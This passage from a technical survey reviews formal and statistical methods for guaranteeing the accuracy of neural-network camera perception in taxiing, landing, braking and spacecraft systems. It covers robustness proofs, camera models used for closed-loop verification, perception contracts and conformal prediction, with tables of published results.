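4. Each selected pixel scores at least as high as every pixel that the limits could permit for its keypoint.

If the program is infeasible, meaning it has no solution, this proves that no altered image can break the limits. Any image that did would produce heatmaps inside the over-approximation, and the highest pixels of those heatmaps would satisfy all four conditions, so the program would have a solution.

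If the solver finds a solution, the verdict is "unknown", because the over-approximation also contains heatmaps that no altered image produces, and the solution may be one of them. Kouvaros and colleagues' verifier, by contrast, supports its negative answers with actual images, some of which look the same as the originals.

Luo and Liu illustrate the program with two keypoints in a 3 × 3 pixel image. The correct pixel for the first keypoint scores between −2 and 2, and the correct pixel for the second between −0.9 and 1.1. All other pixels score between −5.1 and −4.9. No wrong pixel can outscore the correct one, so the program is infeasible. In a second version, the score ranges are different, and the bottom-right pixel can have the highest score in both heatmaps. The four coordinate errors are then 1, 1, 2 and 2. Their sum of 6 exceeds the joint limit of 1, so the program has a solution.

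For 23 heatmaps of 64 × 64 pixels, the program initially needs about 94,000 switches, one per pixel. Luo and Liu remove every pixel whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some permitted pixel. When four objects appeared beside the aircraft, removing these pixels left about 53 switches on average at full tolerance. When the objects overlapped the aircraft, the scores varied more and about 820 switches remained.

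### Results for a parked aircraft

Luo and Liu compared the two methods on the parked-aircraft task, using a network with about 657,000 parameters that takes 64 × 64 pixel images. Full tolerance again means 10 degrees in each angle and 4, 4 and 20 metres in position. For comparison, they tested 100 altered images drawn at random from each perturbation set and counted the set as passed if all 100 met the limits.

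| Image change | Tolerance | Passed testing | Joint proof | Separate proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object beside the aircraft | Full | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| One object beside the aircraft | Half | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| One object beside the aircraft | One fifth | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| One object beside the aircraft | One tenth | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |
| One object overlapping the aircraft | Full | 100% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
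| Four objects overlapping the aircraft | Full | 100% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| Brightness, up to 2 levels out of 255 | Full | 100% | 99.0% | 54.5% |
| Contrast, up to 1% | Full | 100% | 99.5% | 54.0% |

The joint method proves far more than the separate method, which proves nothing at half the tolerance. Joint proofs take longer, however. With one object beside the aircraft at full tolerance, they averaged about 12 seconds, compared with about 8 for separate proofs. With four overlapping objects, they took 231 seconds, compared with 66.

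A tenth of the tolerance is 1 degree and 0.4, 0.4 and 2 metres, which is closer to what a vehicle might need near the ground. The percentages at this tolerance exclude 103 of the 200 images, because the network's keypoints broke the limits even before the images were altered. Of the other 97, 86 passed testing, and the joint method proved 10 of those robust. The other 76 that passed could be robust, or they could fail on altered images that the random tests missed. Luo and Liu attribute the gap between testing and proof to the over-approximation, which matters more as the limits get tighter.

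The joint method also relies more on the linear formula than the separate method does. The pose tolerance limits only six numbers, but the keypoints have 46 coordinates, so many combinations of large keypoint errors cancel out in the formula, and only the edges of the image limit them. The formula is least reliable for large errors, and Luo and colleagues sampled only the small boxes when they tested it. A joint proof guarantees that the keypoints satisfy the linear limits, but not that the solved pose is within 4, 4 and 20 metres.

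The image changes were also narrow. Each perturbation set consists of weighted averages of the original photograph and one to four copies of it, each with a single person, vehicle or other object pasted in at a fixed place. The objects are at most 150 pixels across in a 1,920 × 1,200 photograph, or about 5 × 8 pixels after the reduction to 64 × 64. A proof for one object covers every level of opacity at that place, but not the same object a metre to the left. Because the weights add up to 1, a set with four objects includes an image in which each is a quarter visible, but none in which all four are fully visible. No set includes camera movement.

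## Proofs that cover every camera position and the moving vehicle

A proof about one photograph and its altered copies is of little use once the vehicle has moved. In the taxiing task, the aircraft travels at 5 metres per second and updates its steering once a second, so the camera takes each new image 5 metres further on. Errors can also build up, because each one affects where the camera takes the next image. Closed-loop verification tries to prove that this cycle of camera, network, controller and vehicle stays safe over many steps.

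Such a proof needs a mathematical model of how the camera's position determines the image. The verifier can then start from a range of positions, such as 2.0 to 2.2 metres from the centreline, and bound every image the camera could take there. Researchers either derive the camera model from geometry or train a second network to imitate the camera.

### Writing the camera as a network

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) modeled the camera geometrically to verify a network that controls a landing aircraft. They represented the runway as two lines and made each pixel of the 16 × 16 image either on or off. They wrote the camera model as a ReLU network and attached it to the controller network, so that an ordinary neural network verifier could check the two together.

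The pinhole camera model divides by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly because it can only compute piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry moved the division out of the network by describing the aircraft's position with the image coordinates of the two ends of a runway line, instead of the aircraft's height, distance and pitch angle. The two descriptions are interchangeable because each position of the aircraft puts the ends of the line in different places in the image.

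The camera network then has to decide which pixels lie on the line. A pixel does if the line crosses one of its four sides. This happens when the corners of that side lie on opposite sides of the line, and the ends of the line lie on opposite sides of the pixel's side. Each of these comparisons asks whether two numbers a and b have the same sign, which is true exactly when

|a + b| = |a| + |b|

Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The whole test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for both lines in a 16 × 16 image. This network needs no training because the dimensions of the camera and the pixel grid determine its weights.

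To handle the aircraft's motion, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible line positions into 4,096 cubes. They calculated how much the controller's command could vary within a cube before the aircraft might reach an unsafe state. The verifier then only had to check that the command stayed within this limit in each cube, and it found the controller safe. Each check took 76 seconds on average, so all 4,096 would take about three and a half days.

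However, the property was modest, since the aircraft only had to avoid one unsafe combination of distance, height and pitch for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The command could vary by 1.1 radians (63 degrees) per second, which is very loose for an aircraft's pitch. The model also assumes constant speed, a course straight towards the runway and an image without noise.

### An estimator with an error bound for a whole region

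*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses a camera model to design an estimator rather than to check a finished controller. The estimator is a network that estimates the camera's full pose from an image of a flat target of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a set of runway markings. The paper's geometric generative model stores the target as polygons, 2 for a slow-vehicle sign and 19 for the runway markings. It projects the corners of each polygon into the image, switches on the pixels inside, and combines the results. The model has fixed weights and runs only during design, to supply images for training and testing the estimator.

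The error bound comes from a grid of poses with step η. Santa Cruz and colleagues generate the image for every grid pose and record the estimator's largest error, ε. For a camera between grid poses, they reason as follows:

1. The nearest grid pose is at most η away from the true pose.
2. Nearby poses give similar images, and similar images give similar estimates. If the image changes by at most L_C per unit of movement, and the estimate by at most L_N per unit of change in the image, the estimates at the two poses differ by at most L_C · L_N · η.
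3. The estimate at the grid pose is off by at most ε.

Adding the three distances gives

error ≤ η(L_C · L_N + 1) + ε

No estimator can be accurate if two distant poses produce the same image. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore require identifiability, meaning that any two poses with the same image lie within a distance δ of each other. They then replace η with η + δ in the formula. The sign looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, so they excluded such angles from the permitted region. After that, no two grid poses gave the same image, and they set δ to zero.

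A pixel budget allows for differences between the camera's image and the modelled one. If at most n pixels differ, the bound grows by L_N · √n, wherever those pixels are. A large object in front of the target or a change in overall lighting would exceed the budget. The target must also be fully in view, and each pixel must be either on or off.

The table shows the results for simulated images with grid steps of 50 mm and 5 degrees. The model runway markings are 30 cm long and 10 cm wide.

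| | Slow-vehicle sign | Runway markings |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the camera | 0.35 to 1.5 m | 1.2 to 4 m |
| Poses in the grid | 1.58 million | 5.83 million |
| L_C · L_N | 0.165 | 0.398 |
| Median position error | 57 mm | 128 mm |
| Largest position error on the grid, ε | 375 mm | 1,963 mm |
| Stated bound on position error | 434 mm | 2,033 mm |
| Largest angle error on the grid | 16.0° | 24.5° |
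| Stated bound on angle error | 21.8° | 31.5° |

For the sign, the formula gives 50 × (0.165 + 1) + 375, or about 434 mm. Most of the bound is the estimator's worst error, which a better estimator would reduce.

The bounds for the runway markings are too loose to be useful. The permitted region extends 600 mm to either side, 600 mm up and down, and from 1,200 to 4,000 mm in distance. A program that ignored the image and always returned the middle of the region would never be more than 1,637 mm off, and its angle error would never exceed 20 degrees.

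The treatment of poses between grid points is also flawed. If L_C · L_N were 0.165, moving the camera back by 1 metre could change the estimate by at most 0.165 metres. The estimate would then be at least 0.42 metres off at one of the two positions, but the largest measured error is 0.375 metres. The true constant must therefore be larger, and the stated bounds don't follow. The problem is L_C, which Santa Cruz and colleagues set to 1. When pixels can only be on or off, a tiny movement can switch one, so the image has no maximum rate of change. Their tests don't check poses between grid points, because they drew the test poses from the grid. A repaired proof could bound how many pixels can change within one grid step.

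### Using the camera model as a filter

An earlier design by the same group avoids both problems. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, divide the permitted region into cells. For each cell, they compute which pixels the runway could occupy from anywhere inside it, erase all other pixels from the camera's image, and check whether the remaining pixels form a runway as seen from that cell. The cell that passes contains the true position, provided nothing else in the scene looks like a runway and no clutter touches the pixels near the runway.

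A separate network estimates the position from the filtered image. If the estimate falls outside the cell, the system uses the centre of the cell instead. The error bound therefore depends on the size of the cell, not on the quality of the network, and smaller cells give a tighter bound. The cells have to be prepared in advance, which took about nine hours of computing for 27 cells.

The group tested both designs on images from an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel and so suits images with only two levels. The camera took 1,320 frames of the model runway among other objects. In 2023, Santa Cruz and Shoukry reported combined position and angle errors, in metres and radians, of 0.078 and 0.045 for two of the images. The 2026 paper shows twelve frames, all with errors within the bounds. However, the test region was only 20 cm by 20 cm, with an angle range of 0.2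 radians, so an estimator that always gave the centre of these ranges would have had an error below 0.18.

Geometry works well for painted markings, but nobody can write formulas for worn paint, wet concrete and cloud shadows. Estornell and colleagues propagate their bounds for separately moving objects through the controller and the vehicle's motion, but they still have to describe the scene object by object.

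### Training a network to imitate the camera

Katz and colleagues learned the camera model from examples instead. They collected 10,000 runway images from the X-Plane flight simulator, each with known cross-track and heading errors, and reduced them to 8 × 16 pixels. They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on these images. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from the originals. The generator takes four inputs: the two errors and two numbers that control the image's appearance, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

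They then joined the generator to the small taxiing network of Julian and colleagues. The combination takes four numbers instead of 128 pixels, so a verifier can split the ranges of its inputs. The proof covers the aircraft's motion as follows:

1. Divide the possible combinations of position and heading into cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the lowest and highest steering angle that any generated image could cause.
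3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
4. Mark the cells that lie off the runway. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft could enter a marked cell, and repeat until no new marks appear.

The equations of motion in step 3 are

p ← p + v · Δt · sin θ

θ ← θ + (v / L) · Δt · tan φ

where p is the cross-track error, θ the heading error, φ the steering angle, v the speed of 5 metres per second and L the 5 metres between the front and back wheels. Suppose the heading in a cell is between 0 and 0.16 degrees, and the verifier finds steering angles between −1.6 and −1.4 degrees. After one second, the heading is between −1.6 and −1.24 degrees. If each cell covers 0.16 degrees, the aircraft could be in any of three or four cells. The analysis has to follow all of them, though in reality the aircraft enters only one.

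Unmarked cells are safe, but a marked cell may also be safe because the ranges in steps 2 and 3 are over-approximations. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and reaches an area near its centre within a few seconds, for every image the generator can produce.

Akinwande and colleagues give the number of cells as 128 × 128, covering 10 metres and 10 degrees to either side. In the 2026 competition, one verifier needed at most 1.6 seconds for similar questions about the same network. At that rate, one question for each of the 16,384 cells would take about seven hours on one machine. For harder tasks, the main obstacle is the number of cells. Dividing each of the six numbers in a landing aircraft's pose into 128 steps would give more than 4 trillion cells.

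The proof also covers only images like those in the generator's training data. Katz and colleagues took their images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the proof doesn't cover a runway crossing like the one where Boeing's TaxiNet failed. Its coverage depends on the ranges of the two appearance numbers as well. The generator was trained with values between −1 and 1, but Akinwande and colleagues give the benchmark's range as −0.8 to 0.8, which includes only 64% of the combinations.

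A generator that never makes the difficult images can make the safety proof easier, because the controller has fewer images to handle, but the proof is then weaker evidence of safety. Simple networks are easier to verify, so Katz and colleagues first trained a large generator and then a small one to copy its images. When they trained a small generator directly as a GAN, it showed signs of producing too little variety.

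### One image for each position

The appearance numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range of them corresponds to, say, an ordinary afternoon. They also widen the verifier's bounds. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes them by using a camera model that produces exactly one image for each state of the system.

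They trained it to minimise two differences at once:

image difference + λ · (controller's command for the modelled image − its command for the original image)²

In a task where a car has to climb a hill, a model trained only on image differences had a smaller image error than one also trained with the second term. But the controller's commands were off by 0.248 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.018 when the second term was included. The second term also reduced the difference between the car's simulated path and its path with the original camera from 3.05% to 0.07% of the range of positions and speeds. Camera models with similar image errors can therefore cause quite different behaviour.

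The table compares this model with a GAN on two of Geng and colleagues' four tasks. The "width of the bounds" is the remaining uncertainty about how safely the system meets its requirement, averaged over ten starting regions.

| Task and measure | GAN | One image per state |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: difference from the original path | 5.49% | 0.80% |
| Balancing a pole: width of the bounds | 0.963 | 0.014 |
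| Braking behind a stopped car: difference from the original path | 5.26% | 4.45% |
| Braking behind a stopped car: width of the bounds | 1.832 | 0.477 |

The bounds are tighter partly because the model has only one image for each position. The proof covers all positions, but not the other images the camera could take at each one, in different light or with different tyre marks. The second training term also ties the model to a particular controller, so engineers who retrain the controller have to check the camera model again and perhaps retrain it.

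### Variation with a physical meaning

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues reintroduced the variation, but as physical quantities such as lighting. An engineer can then choose a range of conditions and know what the proof covers. In their model, the state determines the geometry of the scene, while the conditions rescale and shift whole layers of the picture. This keeps the conditions from moving the runway, but it probably also makes a shadow moving across the runway hard to represent. Unlike Geng and colleagues, they trained the model on the images alone, without reference to the controller.

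They modelled the taxiing task but did not repeat the taxiing proof. The table compares their models with the GANs on simulated images held out from training. Structural similarity measures how closely the shapes in two images match, and identical images score 1.

| Camera model | Parameters | Typical pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing: Katz and colleagues' small generator | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
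| Taxiing: smallest new model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing: largest new model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, colour: GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour: new model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The proofs concern emergency braking. One network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a 32 × 32 pixel image, 20 times a second, and a second network sets the brakes. The starting distance can be up to 60 metres and the speed up to 30 metres per second. This range of distances and speeds is divided into 10,000 cells.

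For each cell, the procedure first simulates many runs to look for a collision. If it finds none, it calculates which states the vehicle could reach. When the bounds are too wide, it splits the cell or treats the neurons' on and off cases separately. For cells that are still undecided, it also works backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to it. If the vehicle cannot be in any of those states at some intermediate step, the cell is safe. The backward calculation settled 3,774 cells that the forward methods could not.

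| Camera model and verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, earlier verifier by Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe because the vehicle cannot stop in time under any controller. Full braking slows it by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. The procedure found about 35% of the cells unsafe, and no controller could prevent a collision from about 32% of the starting region.

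Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells in the colour version, and estimated that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. The choice of distance network also affects how much computation the proofs need. In roughly 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells with a small convolutional network whose average error was 0.384 metres, and 10 cells with a larger attention-based network whose average error was 0.166 metres. The more accurate network would be preferable on the road, but it is much harder to prove anything about it.

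### The gap between modelled and real images

All these guarantees hold only for the images that the camera model produces. Estornell and colleagues see this as a weakness of learned models in particular, because nothing guarantees that a trained generator can produce every relevant image. Geometric models have the same problem when the real scene differs from their formulas.

The researchers measure the gap in different ways.

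| Study | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | Corners of the sign in modelled and camera images | Up to about 3 pixels apart at 640 × 480 |
| Katz and colleagues | Each training image and the closest image that the generator can make | A distribution of distances, used to choose between generators |
| Geng and colleagues | Paths of the system with the model and with the original camera | Average differences of 0.07% to 4.45% of the state range |
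| Akinwande and colleagues | Modelled images and unseen simulated images | The pixel errors and similarities given above |

Only Santa Cruz and colleagues used a physical camera, and only their bound includes a term for the difference between modelled and real images. If the corners are 3 pixels off and the sign's outline is 600 pixels long, roughly 1,800 pixels could be wrong, and the pixel budget can include them. For the learned models, Katz and colleagues measure how close a training image is to the modelled set, but the proof doesn't cover images outside that set, even those close to it.

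Small differences could matter, because Julian and colleagues found that changing each pixel by at most 0.028 was enough to steer the aircraft off the taxiway. The best taxiing model has a typical pixel error of 0.032, which is larger if both studies use the same brightness scale. Modelling errors are unlikely to form the most harmful pattern in image after image, as the changes Julian and colleagues used did, but a proof is supposed to rule out unlikely cases too.

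Geng and colleagues compare paths rather than pixels, which is more informative because it measures the effect on the vehicle. They also propose adding the measured differences to the reachable set to obtain a guarantee for the original system that holds with a stated probability. (The next section explains the statistical method.) This accounts for differences between the model and the camera that supplied the test runs, which was simulated in their experiments. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a camera.

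### Assuming a limit on the error

Engineers can avoid modelling images by using a perception contract, which sets a limit on the error of the network's estimate. They prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the error stays within this limit. The proof needs only the controller and the equations of motion.

The taxiing controller is simple enough to show how this works. Suppose the estimates of cross-track and heading error are off by e_p metres and e_θ degrees. The steering rule from Katz and colleagues becomes

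φ = −0.74(p + e_p) − 0.44(θ + e_θ)

For small angles and continuous steering, combining this rule with the equations of motion gives

p″ + 0.44p′ + 0.065p = −0.065(e_p + 0.6e_θ)

where p′ is the speed at which the aircraft moves sideways and p″ its sideways acceleration. If the errors are constant, the aircraft settles e_p + 0.6e_θ metres from the centreline, on the opposite side. Errors that vary in the worst possible way can push it only about 1% further, because the motion is strongly damped. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points along it therefore satisfies

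|p| ≤ 1.01 × (E_p + 0.6E_θ)

at all times, where E_p and E_θ are the largest permitted errors.

If the network's errors stay within the tolerances used by Kadron and colleagues, 1 metre for distance and 5 degrees for heading, the aircraft stays within about 4 metres of the centreline. That meets the 8-metre limit used by Păsăreanu and colleagues but not Boeing's 1.5-metre limit. To meet Boeing's limit with distance errors of up to 1 metre, the heading estimate would have to be accurate to within about 0.8 degrees. The heading estimates of the large TaxiNet that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed were off by 7.86 degrees on average.

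The calculation takes a few lines and applies to networks of any size, in any weather. It also tells engineers which of the two estimates needs more improvement. But someone still has to show that the network respects the contract. Santa Cruz and colleagues object that controllers designed to tolerate perception errors assume a bound instead of deriving one, and that the evidence for perception contracts is usually statistical. A sound version of their bound could be used to prove that a network respects its contract, but only for flat, known targets. For a network that processes ordinary camera images, engineers have to estimate the limit from recorded errors.

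## Error intervals with a statistical guarantee

Engineers can use recorded errors to set an error limit for a network of any size, provided they accept that errors on some images will exceed it. The network can also learn to output a useful estimate of its own uncertainty, but without a guarantee. Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out images to build intervals that contain the true value at a chosen average rate, such as 99%.

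### A network that outputs its own uncertainty

The landing network of Valentin and colleagues outputs two numbers for each keypoint coordinate, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together they describe a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, over the possible true values y. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which apart from a constant is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

The first term is large when the error is large compared with σ. The second grows with σ, which discourages the network from predicting a large σ for every image. If μ is off by 1 metre, the loss is 1.31 for σ = 0.5, 0.50 for σ = 1 and 0.82 for σ = 2. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. That size isn't known in advance, so the network learns to output the typical error for images similar to its input.

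Training the estimate μ and its uncertainty σ together can make the estimates worse. Because the loss divides the squared error by σ², the network can reduce its loss on a difficult image by raising σ instead of improving μ. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by freezing a trained keypoint network and adding layers that learn only the uncertainty. The estimates stay the same, so engineers may not have to validate them again.

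On a large collection of everyday photographs, Klushyn and colleagues found that a Student-t distribution, which allows for more very large errors, described the keypoint errors better than a bell curve. The difference matters most for rare failures. With a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, about 1 error in 200 falls beyond four standard deviations, compared with about 1 in 16,000 for a bell curve with the same standard deviation.

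### Calibration and sharpness

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so its 90% intervals contain the true value for 90% of images. Valentin and colleagues found that their network was slightly overconfident on validation images. For safety-critical use, they suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20%.

A calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose the aircraft's positions in the test images follow a bell curve around the centreline with a standard deviation of 3 metres. A network that outputs μ = 0 and σ = 3 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but a controller that relied on it would never correct the aircraft's distance from the centreline.

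Such a network lacks sharpness, which measures how narrow the stated distributions are. Its 90% interval always extends 4.9 metres to either side, compared with only 0.5 metres for a calibrated network with σ = 0.3.

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026), which tests intervals for object positions on three driving datasets, makes a similar point about coverage, the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. Enormous intervals achieve high coverage trivially. The paper therefore also reports an interval score, in which α is the permitted miss rate and lower is better:

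width + (2/α) × distance from the true value to the interval

At α = 0.1, an interval 2 metres wide scores 2 if it contains the true value and 12 if it misses by half a metre.

### Split conformal prediction

The simplest form of conformal prediction works with any trained network:

1. Set aside n calibration images with known true values, none of them used in training.
2. Run the network on each one and record the absolute error.
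3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. Take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new image with estimate f(x), output the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 999 calibration images and 99% coverage, the margin on each side of an estimate is the 990th smallest calibration error, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. If that error is 1.4 metres, an estimate of 3.2 metres gets an interval from 1.8 to 4.6 metres.

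The method assumes that the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If the new image's unknown error is ranked with the 999 recorded ones, it is therefore equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The interval contains the true value if the new error is among the 990 smallest, which has a probability of 99%. This argument holds for any network design and does not require the errors to follow a bell curve.

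The 99% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For 95% of sets of 999 images, the true miss rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and nearly half of all sets give less than 99% coverage. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures this effect for predicted driving paths. Average coverage met the 90% target, but only 55.4% of 1,000 trials reached it. An engineer who wants at least 95% confidence in 99% coverage can use the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th, which widens the interval.

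### Why rare failures need so many images

The position in step 3 can't exceed n, because there are only n recorded errors. A finite interval therefore requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

| Permitted miss rate α | Fewest calibration images |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9,999,999 |

With the smallest permitted number of images, q is the largest recorded error, so one mislabelled image could set the width of every interval. A camera that takes 30 images per second would collect ten million in under four days, but successive images are nearly identical. The guarantee requires closer to ten million separate approaches. Certification targets can include rates this low.

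The alternative is to assume that the errors follow a particular distribution, as Bruvik and colleagues did with Gaussian pixel errors. The result then depends on the far tail of that distribution, where engineers have few recorded errors to check the assumption against.

### Intervals that adapt to the image

Split conformal prediction gives every image an interval of the same width, which may be needlessly wide at noon and too narrow at night. Conformalized quantile regression lets the width vary. The network learns to output two percentiles of the true value, such as the 5th and the 95th. For the 95th, the training loss is 0.95 for every metre the true value is above the output and 0.05 for every metre it is below. The average loss is lowest when 95% of true values lie below the output.

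These percentiles carry no guarantee of their own, so the engineer corrects them with the calibration images, using the score

E = max(lower − y, y − upper)

The score is positive if the true value lies outside the predicted interval and negative if it lies inside. The engineer sorts the scores, finds q as before, and moves both ends of every interval outwards by q. If q is 0.2 metres, an interval from 3.0 to 3.6 for a clear image becomes 2.8 to 3.8, and one from 1.0 to 6.0 for a dim image becomes 0.8 to 6.2. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) points out that when the predicted intervals are too wide, q is negative and the correction narrows them. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) applies the method to a vehicle's largest sideways deviation, though its network doesn't take images as input.

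If the network already outputs σ, the engineer can divide each calibration error by its image's σ before sorting and then use the interval μ ± qσ. With q = 2.5, an image with σ = 0.2 gets an interval of μ ± 0.5 metres, and one with σ = 1.5 gets μ ± 3.75 metres. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) explains that σ doesn't have to be on the right scale, because calibration finds the factor that corrects it. However, calibration can't correct a σ that is small on the images where the network is badly wrong.

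### From keypoint regions to a pose

*Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) extended conformal prediction to systems that estimate a pose from keypoints. For each calibration image, the method multiplies each keypoint's pixel error by the network's confidence in that keypoint and records the largest product as the image's score. It then chooses a value q from these scores and draws a disk around each estimated keypoint in a new image, with radius q divided by the keypoint's confidence. If q is 2 pixels, a keypoint with confidence 0.5 gets a radius of 4 pixels and one with confidence 0.1 gets 20. Because the score uses the worst keypoint, the chosen rate applies to all the true keypoints in an image lying inside their disks at once.

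Yang and Pavone then take the set of all poses that would place every keypoint inside its disk. The true pose belongs to this set exactly when the true keypoints lie in their disks, so the set has the same coverage as the disks. Using this set avoids the linear formula that proofs about keypoint networks use to convert pixels into metres. Yang and Pavone also calculate an upper limit on the distance between their estimated pose and any pose in the set, which takes about 8 seconds per image.

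They tested the method on photographs of tabletop objects, with 200 calibration images and a 90% target. Coverage generally stayed within five percentage points of the target. The 1,214 test images included the 200 calibration images, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. For some images the disks were so large that the limit on rotation error was 180 degrees, the largest error possible.

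Calibrating each keypoint separately gives much weaker results, because a single missed keypoint excludes the true pose. Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, did this with a 90% target per keypoint, and the pose sets contained the true pose only 56.5% to 72.9% of the time. Enclosing each set in an ellipsoid raised coverage to between 86.5% and 91.1%, but they call this a coincidence that the method doesn't guarantee. The ellipsoids limit position much more tightly than the spheres in earlier methods, because they can stretch along the camera's line of sight, where position is least certain. The faster version of the method takes 39 milliseconds per image.

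### Results for landing, refuelling and spacecraft

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) add margins to the boxes that a network draws around runways. A landing system crops the image to this box before it locates the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off a corner can make the pose estimate wrong. They divide the permitted miss rate equally among the four sides, which is cautious because a bad box often misses on several sides.

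*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (Jang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a camera, GPS and other instruments to estimate the position of a refuelling basket relative to an aircraft's probe. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) applies Yang and Pavone's method to photographs of a spacecraft model taken under two kinds of lighting.

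| Study | Target | Measured coverage | Size of the intervals or regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zouzou and colleagues, runway boxes | 70% | 73.9% to 77.1% | 7 to 12 pixels added per side on average |
| Jang and colleagues, refuelling basket | 90% | 90.6% | ±8 cm along the approach, ±12 cm sideways, ±9 cm vertically |
| Chenni and colleagues, calibrated on synthetic images | 90% | 80.4% and 66.0% | Disk radius of about 11 pixels in two examples |
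| Chenni and colleagues, calibrated on altered synthetic images | 90% | 92.4% to 93.6% | Disk radius of 86 to 111 pixels in the same examples |

The runway target is low, since it allows three boxes in ten to cut off part of the runway. The refuelling figure comes from 790 samples of one simulated flight, so it is weak evidence about other flights. Jang and colleagues also used the intervals in the controller to shrink the area at which the probe aims. This change alone raised the number of well-centred approaches from 34 to 38 out of 50.

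### What breaks the guarantee

Coverage is an average over images, so it can be high even when one group has many misses. Suppose the intervals miss the true value in 0.5% of daytime images and 10.5% of night images. If 95% of images are from daytime and the rest from night, overall coverage is 99%. The main fix is to calibrate each group separately, but then each group needs its own calibration images. Four lighting conditions and five distance ranges make 20 groups, which need at least 1,980 images in total for 99% coverage. The system must also recognise which group a new image belongs to. Even then, the guarantee is an average within each group. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful intervals for every individual image.

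Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because their errors resemble each other. Kadron and colleagues found runs of consecutive large errors in TaxiNet, which show how strong this effect can be. Jang and colleagues took a random tenth of the frames from seven flights to reduce the dependence between them, but acknowledge that the 481 frames they kept are still not exchangeable. Using one frame per flight would be sounder, but would have left them with only seven frames.

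A perception contract requires its error limit to hold throughout a run. If a run has 30 images and each interval misses 1% of the time, anywhere from 1% to 30% of runs could contain a miss, depending on how the misses cluster. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a simple fix that divides the permitted miss rate among the steps. For 99% of runs to contain no miss, each step may then miss only once in 3,000 runs, so calibration requires at least 2,999 runs. Engineers can instead treat each run as a single sample and record its largest error, which requires only 99 runs. One difficult moment can then widen the interval for the entire run, but weighting the steps differently can reduce this effect.

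Changes in conditions are the most dangerous of the three problems, because nothing in the output reveals them. When Chenni and colleagues calibrated on synthetic images, their method gave a plausible set of poses that excluded the true one for 8.0% of the photographs under one kind of lighting and 18.1% under the other. Conditions can also change in ways that don't involve the camera. In the driving data of *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 90% of predictions have errors below 20.2 metres for straight driving and below 29.7 metres for turns.

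Chenni and colleagues corrected their calibration by training another network to make the synthetic images look like the photographs. The spacecraft keeps its position in each altered image, so the true pose is still known. With these images, undetected misses fell to about 3%. The larger disks also made the estimated pose less accurate. Under the first kind of lighting, the median position error rose from 2.6 to about 11 or 12 centimetres.

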